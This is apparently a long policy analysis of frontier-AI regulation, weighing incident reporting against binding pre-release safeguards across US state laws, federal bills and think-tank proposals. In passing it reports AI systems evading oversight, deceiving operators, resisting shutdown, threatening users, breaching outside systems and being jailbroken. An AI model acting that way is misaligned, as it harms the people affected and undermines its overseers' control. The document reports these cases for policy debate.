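Reporting is inexpensive partly because developers already test their models and write up the results for their own purposes. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that passing this information on will cost developers little. Incident reports add to a company's costs only when an incident occurs, and a government can ask for more documents when the incident is more serious. The agency's basic task is to receive reports, which is less expensive than inspecting companies continuously.

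Checking the reports costs more. The California report cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would cost billions of dollars over ten years. A comparable system for AI should be far smaller, because the CISA scheme would cover companies across the country's critical infrastructure, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Even so, most of the savings in a "trust but verify" approach come from trusting reports rather than verifying them. SB 53 preserves those savings by requiring only short reports.

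A reporting duty is also fairly easy to change. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a narrow list of reportable harms, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and revise the list as reports come in. California's legislature has similarly widened the state's data-breach law several times as new threats appeared. A licensing system is harder to undo once an agency exists to issue licences and companies have planned their products around them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues worry that a premature response could entrench policies that don't work.

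Officials would also gain experience they could use under almost any later policy. Toner and Fist hoped the staff of a model registry would be a "seed crystal" around which a larger regulatory capacity could grow. They compared registering a model to registering a corporation in each state where it wants to do business. Developers would have a reason to comply if nobody could legally sell or use an unregistered model.

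*Radical Optionality* is an essay about preparing governments for AI that could change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It recommends reporting as one of the steps to take as soon as possible, because reporting increases a government's ability to regulate without creating significant barriers to innovation. But the essay's premise could justify much more than reporting. If the stakes are that high, virtually anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth doing. That would include many binding rules, unless they slowed useful work so much that they made the odds worse.

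A law that only collects information may be cheap and easy to repeal, but problems that develop while it is in force may still be hard to reverse. The California report gives the example of the early internet, which its designers built for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, the insecure design was too widespread to replace. Something similar could happen with AI agents if thousands of companies build their systems around a model with weak controls while the government is still reviewing reports about it.

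### Agreement and shared facts

Reporting requirements have support from people who disagree about most other AI regulation. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), the controversy over SB 1047 was one reason state legislators in California, New York and Michigan put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability in later bills. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the three state laws already passed. AEI, which is sceptical of regulation, also supports a mandate, and its support gives legislators some political cover to vote for one.

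Some of this agreement is less independent than the list of institutions suggests. Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and the Carnegie guide. Cuéllar, who co-led the report and contributed to the guide, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen, who helped write it, has gone to Cal OES, the office that receives California's incident reports. These people may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. It is also easier for a company to support a duty that requires little of it.

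Supporters hope reports will bring people's views closer together. Bommasani and colleagues expect incident reporting to give regulators and companies a shared understanding of risks, so that they can respond together. This seems plausible where the dispute is mainly about facts. For example, the California report advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot gives a novice more help making a pathogen than a search engine does could come closer to agreeing after seeing good test results.

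Facts won't settle how much risk a society should accept in return for faster medical research. And if only officials see the facts, as with individual incident reports under the state laws, a state official and a company's safety team may come to agree about a model's dangers while legislators and voters argue with much less information.

### Rules that depend on measurement

A rule that forbids models from giving serious help to a would-be bioterrorist can't work well until someone can measure serious help. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues described existing methods of evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc". OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 says that policymakers also have no reliable way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It calls this potentially the most important safety issue of the coming decade.

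OpenAI proposes to add new powers in steps. Congress would first give CAISI, the federal testing centre, permanent legal status, money, technical staff and access to classified computers. The most capable models would have to undergo the centre's tests before release, but only once it had enough expertise. OpenAI calls the requirements in the three state laws a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". So the company accepts a staged plan in principle, but its support stops short of a power to block releases.

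Khan finds that OpenAI's blueprint requires many more steps than it spells out. Risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a ban on federal purchases of unevaluated models all depend on things that don't yet exist, including agreed test methods, measures of self-improvement and loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. Nobody can be held to an obligation to monitor something until there is a way to measure it. Khan writes that the blueprint "compresses what will be a multi-year build into single sentences". It also never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all use the term.

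Transparency is the main exception. Khan considers it the part of the blueprint that a government could set up soonest, because developers have already published safety frameworks and reports, and SB 53 and the European Code of Practice already list what to disclose. Reports could then help produce the missing methods. If five developers described how they test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and three of them used methods that gave consistent results on the same model, the federal testing centre would have three candidates for a national standard and some idea of what each costs to run.

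This is probably the best argument for starting with information, but it doesn't apply to every rule. Toner and Fist noted in 2023 that security requirements were the closest to ready, because standards for other kinds of software, such as ISO 27001, would also protect model weights. A government could require a developer to secure its weights before anyone agreed on how dangerous the model was.

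Reporting duties also need definitions. Congress passed a law on cyber-incident reporting in 2022, and Khan points out that four years later the incidents companies must report still had no settled definition. The states avoided this delay for AI by writing definitions into their statutes, but those definitions have ambiguities and gaps.

Congress could also get the order wrong by overriding state laws too early. It could quickly write a clause that cancels SB 53, but building the federal tests to replace it takes years. Khan warns of a period in which the state duties have ended and the federal system can't yet function. Even the inexpensive first stage, collecting information, would then be missing, although the states had already built it.

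### A bill that only collects information

In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal bill that would require almost nothing from developers except information. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have seven days to report any of the following:

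- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access, unless the behaviour appears only in a test designed to provoke it and doesn't point to similar behaviour in real use
- theft of model weights, or a credible attempt at it
- abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks
- abilities that could materially help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
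- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up or automate AI research, where this could have serious implications for security
- a near miss that only luck or some other outside circumstance prevented from becoming one of the above

The Secretary could add to the list, which is much broader than SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, mainly because nobody has to be hurt and a dangerous ability counts even if no one has used it. Anthropic would very likely have had to report the thousands of software vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found. But the definition of a near miss is narrower than the term suggests. A developer has no near miss to report if its own filter stops an AI assistant from sending private data to a stranger, because the safeguard worked, but it may have one if the assistant fails only because the stranger's server is offline and the consequences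 could have been serious enough.

Officials could enforce the duty by demanding records, issuing subpoenas and fining a developer up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence. The Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the reports, within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A report would have to describe the incident or ability, its known causes and its likely implications for security. The developer would have to add material facts as it learned them.

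The bill requires developers to report information but limits how it can be used. No federal, state or local government could use a report to regulate the developer that filed it or to bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Courts could not admit the report as evidence against the developer. Agencies could still use it to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and anyone who learned of the same events independently could still sue over them.

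These terms should make developers more willing to report, but they also weaken the link between information and later rules that a staged plan needs. Suppose a report reveals that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The Commerce Department could warn other agencies and perhaps demand a quick fix. It is doubtful that the department could then require the developer to pass a test before its next release, because the exception for preventing risks supports such a requirement while the ban on using reports to regulate counts against it. The bill would help a later Congress decide whether to pass a new law, which it could do despite the ban, but regulators with existing powers might be less able to act on a danger because they had learned of it from a report.

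### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers helps show when collecting information first is the better choice. Suppose a risk from frontier AI has a 0.5 probability of being serious. If it is serious and nobody prevents it, it will do 100 units of harm. Strict rules would prevent all of that harm but impose a burden of 30 units. Collecting information imposes a burden of 2 units and, we assume for now, always reveals whether the risk is serious.

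Doing nothing has an expected loss of 50, from an even chance of losing 100. Adopting rules now means a loss of 30, whether or not they are needed. Collecting information first means a loss of 2, plus an average of 15 for the even chance that the government then needs the rules. Harm might also arrive during the collection. If the probability of this is q when the risk is serious, the delay adds 50q, since the risk is serious only half the time. The government would still adopt the rules afterwards to prevent a repetition, so the total expected loss from collecting first is 17 + 50q.

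Collecting first therefore beats immediate rules as long as q, the chance of harm during collection, is below 0.26. Avoiding unnecessary rules saves 13 on average, after subtracting the cost of the reports, while the delay loses 50q. If q were 10 percent, the total would be 22, compared with 30 for immediate rules. If q were 40 percent, the total would be 37, and the government should have adopted the rules at once.

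The result is quite sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Cost of rules now | Cost of collecting first | Collecting first wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 30 | 17 + 50q | q is below 0.26 |
| The risk is serious with probability 0.8 | 30 | 26 + 80q | q is below 0.05 |
| The harm would be 1,000 | 30 | 17 + 500q | q is below 0.026 |
| Rules written early, without reports, have only an 80 percent chance of preventing the harm | 40 | 17 + 50q | q is below 0.46 |
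| The government adopts rules and reporting together, and repeals the rules at a total cost of 10 if the risk proves mild | 22 | 17 + 50q | q is below 0.1 |

The size of the harm matters a great deal. With a harm of 1,000, even a 3 percent chance of disaster during collection is too high to justify collecting first, which is a problem for a policy aimed at catastrophic risks. But supporters of collecting first believe that rules written with good evidence work better, and if they are right, a government can justify waiting longer. Rules and reports can also start at the same time, as in the last row. How much this helps depends on whether a government would actually repeal strict rules it found it didn't need.

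The most generous assumption so far is that reports always reveal a serious risk. Suppose instead that they reveal it with probability s, and that if they don't, no rules follow and the full harm of 100 occurs. Take q to be 0.1. When the risk is serious, the average cost is 40 if the reports reveal it (30 for the rules and 10 for harm during the delay) and 100 if they don't. With an even chance that the risk is mild, and 2 spent on collection, the overall expected cost is 52 - 30s.

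Immediate rules are now the better choice if s is below about 0.73. Even if harm could never arrive during collection, the reports would have to reveal a serious risk about 63 percent of the time to justify waiting. That is a demanding standard. The reporting duty has to cover the right events, the developer has to report them candidly, officials have to understand the reports, and someone with the power to adopt rules has to adopt them. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of happening, all four happen only about 66 percent of the time, which isn't enough when q is 0.1.

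## The case for binding safeguards from the start

Reporting protects people only if someone acts on the report. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice real help making a nerve agent, publishes an accurate summary, and releases the model the same day. SB 53 would not stop the release as long as the company's own safety framework allowed it. Advocates of binding safeguards from the start think governments should already have the power to block such a release.

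Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, holds this view. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, which Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies also signed, ARI (2026) called the companies' voluntary openness a step forward that goes only as far as the companies allow. The signatories wanted mandatory government safety standards and independent examination of models before companies use them internally as well as before release. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

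### Reports that come too late

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws involve harm that has already happened, so under those three, a new danger is reported only after it has harmed someone. Until then, a good safety record can mislead people. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes made it easier to neglect warnings. A duty to report near misses would have helped only if somebody able to stop the launch had taken the reports seriously.

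Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, draws a similar lesson from national security, where he says the worst failures often come when officials "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis". According to Senator Warner's office (2026), his Secure AI Development Act would require government testing before deployment and make incident reporting voluntary. This is almost the reverse of what California did.

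Those who would collect information first can reply that they want test results and risk assessments, which arrive before any harm, as well as incident reports. Their more serious objection is that nobody yet knows which standards work. A government test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might measure the wrong things and pass a dangerous model, and the developer could then tell customers that the government had cleared it. ARI's own plan lists what a safety framework must contain but doesn't define how much help with a weapon is too much. This is a good objection to a detailed standard for dangerous capabilities, but a weak one to a rule on securing model weights, for which standards from ordinary software already exist.

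### Harm that cannot be undone

If a regulator wrongly holds back a safe model for three months, the public loses three months of its benefits. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people will copy them and nobody can get them all back. A pathogen that has spread can't be recalled either. It makes sense to accept more temporary mistakes in order to avoid permanent ones, and the last section's calculation supported this for very large harms.

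But not every release is permanent. When a company runs a model on its own computers and customers only send it requests, the company can switch it off. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the order effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. The government later lifted the restrictions. So for a hosted model, the irreversible part is whatever people did with it before the suspension, such as stealing a hospital's records or learning how to make a toxin.

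Internal use is harder to classify. A company can shut down a model it has never released. But if that model has spent six months helping to design its successor, the company may not be able to tell which of the model's contributions to remove from the new design.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that regulation can also do lasting damage if it entrenches policies that don't work. Sexton, who supports mandatory review, concedes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, or even decades if its rules are too strict. Sexton's example is a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. A similar delay to a model that helps find new medicines would harm patients without that harm appearing in any incident report.

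The irreversibility argument therefore most strongly supports strict rules for publishing model weights, protecting them from theft, and letting a model build the next one with little supervision. It gives much less support for strict rules on a chatbot that its developer can quickly withdraw.

### What competition does to a cautious developer

A company that delays a release to do more safety work may lose customers to one that doesn't. Take two developers competing for a market worth 100 (all the numbers here are invented). Each can spend three extra months on safety at a cost of 5. If they make the same choice they split the market evenly. If only one waits, the other takes 70. Each early release also costs both companies 10 in expected damage, because an accident would turn the public against the whole industry. One company's outcomes are then:

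| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 45 | 15 |
| It releases early | 60 | 30 |

Releasing early is better for each company whatever its rival does. So both release early and get 30 each, although they would get 45 each if both waited. A rule that makes both wait is worth 15 to each company, not counting the benefit to the public.

A reporting duty would change the outcome only if it lowered the payoff from releasing early by more than 15, perhaps because customers read the reports and left. Customers can read the risk summaries that the state laws require large developers to publish, but not individual incident reports.

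ARI offers some evidence that this pressure is real. It writes that over two years, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and no outside standard prevented this. The pattern fits the argument well, but competition may not fully explain it, since a company might also drop a commitment because it was badly designed.

The calculation holds only if the three months of safety work make an accident less likely. If a regulator requires the wrong work, both companies lose 5 and the chance of an accident stays the same. Each then gets 25 instead of the 30 it would have had with no rule. A rule also can't remove pressure from competitors in countries where it doesn't apply. Collecting information first would give the regulator a better idea of which work to require, but the cautious developer would keep losing business until a rule was in place.

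### Asking for more evidence

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, 17 researchers argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers commit to far-reaching rules. Two of them, Bommasani and Li, later helped write the California report.

Casper and colleagues think this standard can defeat itself, because the evidence that reaches policymakers is biased. Developers decide what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an assistant for web browsing, threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. It is easier to catch a model insulting an ethnic group than to find the subtler associations that affect how it describes people. And companies produce much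 of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

An industry may also ask for more evidence in order to avoid regulation. Casper and colleagues describe this pattern in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three similar-sounding quotations without names and invite readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 researchers had commercial ties that their article didn't disclose.

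Calls for more evidence of AI risk were more defensible than the tobacco industry's similar calls. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, so asking for more was unreasonable. In 2024 the evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties was thin, and people could be right about that even if they had a financial interest or sounded like tobacco lobbyists.

Casper and colleagues' recommendation is closer to collecting information first than their criticism might suggest. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason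 to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now.

Their 15 proposals include registering models that a company never intends to release, recording whether it has a way to shut its models down, and reporting incidents. A few go further than the American state laws did at first, by requiring every frontier developer to have an independent risk assessment and allowing courts to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers now commonly warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may one day help someone who sues the company. A duty to keep records would make it harder to stay silent, and a company with unusually poor records would have reason to worry about a lawsuit. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act described earlier would remove that worry, at least for incident reports, because it bars their use in court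 as evidence against the developer.

Supporters of collecting first can accept nearly all of this. Some companies may object that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. The remaining disagreement is about when the evidence is good enough for substantive rules, and Casper and colleagues don't supply a test for that either. The answer may differ by risk. Sexton wrote in August 2026 that catastrophic effects were still theoretical, but that the capabilities, especially for cyberattacks, were not.

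### Three proposals

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed plan for binding federal rules. It covers any developer that has started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. The developer must publish a safety framework that deals with five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
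- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each risk, the framework must explain how the company tests for it, which results require a response, and when the company will notify federal authorities. These requirements are much like those in the state laws, except that a regulator sets a minimum for the content and updates it regularly. The methods can change as safety science improves, but the level of protection can't fall below that of the previous cycle.

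Government examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. They would test the models, and a standing team would inspect the company, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI wants both because a test can reveal that a model has passed a danger threshold without the company acting on it, while an inspection can reveal that the company never ran the test.

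ARI also asks for more information than the state laws do, particularly about AI systems that do AI research. Developers would file a confidential report every quarter, with measures such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that a human examined. They would have to report any important change between reports within four business days. If a company handed half of its research computing to AI agents in a single month, while its engineers went from checking one result in five to one in fifty, the regulator would learn of it within days. ARI singles out automated AI research because faster research could increase all the other risks, and could move faster than the regulator can revise its standards.

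In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent. The whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Third Way's simpler proposal would bar a company from releasing a frontier model unless an independent reviewer finds it safe to release. Sexton would give the job to either CAISI (the federal testing centre) or government-licensed private auditors. Decisions to block a model should be time-limited and reversible where possible, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure could get early access to new models.

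Sexton contrasts this with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Under that bill, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. But the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether the public should get the model.

The third proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who releases a model without complying faces a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation,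 whereas California caps the fine at $1 million per violation.

The department would run classified tests in which teams try to break the model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible standards and licences, and it would update the plan every year. It would also have to propose options for nationalising AI development if superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

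The bill's definitions need revision. For example, the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include any case in which a system behaves contrary to its operator's instructions. Read literally, that covers a customer-service chatbot that answers in English when its operator has told it to use French.

### Whether release must wait for the results

The ARI plan and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both collect a lot of information. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions, so it is also a staged plan, with a severe penalty for refusing to take part. The proposals differ mainly in what happens when the results are bad.

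| | ARI | Sexton | U.S. Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Government at first, perhaps joined later by accredited private firms | CAISI or licensed private auditors | Department of Energy |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | Yes, under the stopping conditions in the framework or by emergency order | Yes | Not by itself |
| Does it restrict internal use? | Yes | No, the decision concerns public release | No |

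Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the department would formally warn the company whose model can help a novice with a nerve agent, and recommend safeguards. The company could still release the model if it had cooperated, because the bill sets no pass mark. It isn't clear that the company would have to wait for the tests to finish, because joining the programme and handing over what the department asked for might be enough to comply. Third Way's reviewer would block the release. Under ARI's plan, the company's framework would have to specify in advance which results would require it to stop. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a new safeguard was adequate, work on the model or its release would halt until they agreed.

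So the bill, despite its fines, is closer to the case for collecting first than to Third Way's position. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on it in September 2026, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were considering stronger powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes negotiations over a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan that combines federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits with mandatory incident reports. The plan's penalties were still undecided.

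Third Way argues that the American government already blocks models but does it badly. The order against Fable 5 came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and called officials who had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and received no such order. The administration never explained what had made Fable 5 safe enough to return. According to ARI, the administration also asked OpenAI that June to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. If officials are going to stop releases anyway, a published standard and a right to go to court would protect the companies as well as the public. This is a strong argument for clear rules, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of how dangerous the models are.

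It doesn't remove the risk of political misuse, however. Sexton admits that any administration with legal authority over releases could use it for reasons other than safety. Private auditors would give the White House less direct control over the decision, but the developers would pay them, and they might approve whatever they reviewed.

### Who would do the testing

The most practical objection is that there aren't enough competent testers. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which is too little to assess models systematically, and wants at least $100 million a year. If five developers each released four models a year, and a thorough test took six weeks, one team could test eight or nine of the twenty. When release has to wait for the result, a shortage of testers either keeps safe models off the market or pushes officials to hurry.

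ARI writes that no healthy market of private examiners exists and that one may never emerge, so under its plan the government would do all the examinations at first. If good private firms appeared, each developer would face one government examination and one private one for each risk. Later, two private firms could do most of the examinations, with the government choosing one of the firms. Developers would pay through a fund that the regulator controls, and no private firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The government would always do some examinations itself and make every decision about whether a framework is good enough.

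Even so, ARI doubts that the government could keep up with continuous examination of every developer and every risk as the industry grows. Only the first phase relies entirely on government examiners, and a law that took effect next year would need them before Congress had paid to train them. Supporters of collecting information first would use that time to collect reports. An agency with nothing to examine has little reason to hire examiners, so ARI would put dedicated funding and special hiring powers in the same law as the standards.

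## The case for voluntary reporting

Voluntary reporting can begin as soon as a company and an agency agree to talk, whereas ARI's plan needs Congress to pass a law and pay for examiners first. Supporters also expect voluntary reporting to produce franker reports than a legal duty would, and to burden small developers less. The US federal government took this route in 2026, though *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that by October White House officials were telling developers that disclosure was "not optional".

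*Kicking the Tires* (2026), a May commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a legal argument for starting with voluntary reporting. It was unclear what law would let the president force developers to submit models for vetting, but existing powers allowed a voluntary version. Developers would offer the federal testing centre any model with materially new capabilities, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would pay to help public and private bodies prepare for whatever the tests revealed. The commentary adds that cooperating might spare companies a public backlash and perhaps stricter formal rules. Because companies would have this incentive to take part, others would have reason to check what they submit.

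### Speed, trust and secrecy

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and no developer has to file a report under it before January 2027. Agencies can issue guidance much faster. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026, a week after the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The agencies labelled it version 1.0 and expect new technical methods to change the details.

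Voluntary reports can also cover events that no legislator thought to list. None of the four kinds of incident in the state laws would have covered the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in late 2026, but the companies told the government anyway. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly required OpenAI to report that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. However, voluntary reporting also lets companies decide how quickly to report. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

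One argument for voluntary reporting is that people say less when they expect their words to be used against them. Suppose an engineer notices that a model in training has twice tried to open a file of passwords, and nobody yet knows why. If the company talks to an agency every week, she might mention it. If the only channel is a statutory form, the company's lawyers will probably decide that the event doesn't meet the definition of a reportable incident, and nobody will file anything. This argument seems right, but a legal duty to report doesn't stop a company from also talking to the agency every week.

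A detailed report also contains information that a company has good reason to protect. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may describe exactly what failed, what engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. It could show competitors how the company trains its agents and show attackers which filter to target. A company that reports voluntarily can leave out the most dangerous details or delay the report until it has fixed the flaw.

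The state laws partly address this concern by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. The US Supreme Court also held in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that the government may owe compensation if it publishes trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Neither protection would stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a state emergency office's computers. The risk of such a breach is a good reason to send sensitive reports to an agency with secure systems and to keep technical details out of the first notice, but it does little to justify making reporting optional.

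### Small developers and fifty states

The cost of reporting doesn't shrink much with the size of the company. Suppose a developer needs to spend $1 million a year on keeping logs, paying a lawyer and having someone on call. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 10 percent for one that brings in $10 million, which might otherwise use the money to pay several engineers.

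This objection would be strong against a law that covered every AI company. The state laws mostly avoid it because few small companies could afford to reach the computing threshold. Those that reach it have lighter duties and may never have an incident to report.

The objection to having many state laws is more serious for large developers. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump presented American leadership in AI as a matter of national and economic security, promised to remove barriers to it, and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. From January 2027, a developer with an incident that affects users everywhere may have to file reports in California, New York and Illinois, with three recipients and two different deadlines. If twenty more states passed laws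 with their own definitions, lawyers could spend the first days after an incident working out who was entitled to what information.

So far the states have avoided most of that problem by using the same definitions. They would accept an equally strict federal rule in place of their own, but voluntary guidance with no deadline would hardly count as one, so the federal approach of 2026 adds to the state duties. An executive order can't repeal a state law either. Congress could override the states, but it could do that with either a mandatory or a voluntary rule. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, is national and compulsory.

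### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, governments can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts apply a much stricter test to many other kinds of compelled speech.

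The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied stricter scrutiny to two state laws in 2024 and found that parts of both were probably unconstitutional. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess how their products might harm children. A frontier developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is much the same, because whether a model might contribute to fifty deaths is a matter of opinion on which experts publicly disagree.

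Defenders of mandatory reports can reply that an incident report mostly states facts, such as what a model did and when. Banks already have to report suspicious payments to the government, and drug companies have to report side effects they learn of. A confidential report also doesn't make the company say anything to the public. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a free-speech challenge from an investment manager that didn't want to disclose its holdings, even privately, to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

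The objection therefore seems weak against a confidential incident report and much stronger against a duty to publish an opinion about risk. But incident reports under the state laws can also require such opinions. A developer must explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and if the event involves deception, the developer must judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

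### Five federal steps in 2026

The table below lists the federal steps in order. Besides the guidance and Curi and colleagues, it draws on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

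| Step | What it asks for | Legal authority | Penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release | The president's general powers; the opening clause names no particular statute | None |
| Executive order, 29 September | Agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | The president's control over federal agencies | None |
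| Accord, late September | Six companies adopt internal controls, audits and board oversight | None; it is a voluntary promise | None |
| Super Intelligence Force statement, 9 October | All developers disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm | None named | None named |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance, 16 October | Developers prepare for incidents, respond to them and notify the government | The agencies' role as advisers | None |

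The June order could have been much stricter. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The final text disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", puts an NSA-led group in charge of designing the voluntary review, and creates a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity. The order mainly gives officials a look at models before release and doesn't set up a system for reporting what goes wrong afterwards.

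Later federal documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, even for ordinary AI agents because of the September order. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, signed the one-page accord. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but declined to sign. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which is fair because it has no timeline or penalty.

On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Stan reports that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget, and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and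 others.

Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have a similar body, FINRA, but federal law requires most of them to join and a government commission oversees it. An AI version without a law behind it would depend on companies choosing to join and stay.

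### Whether the October statement binds anyone

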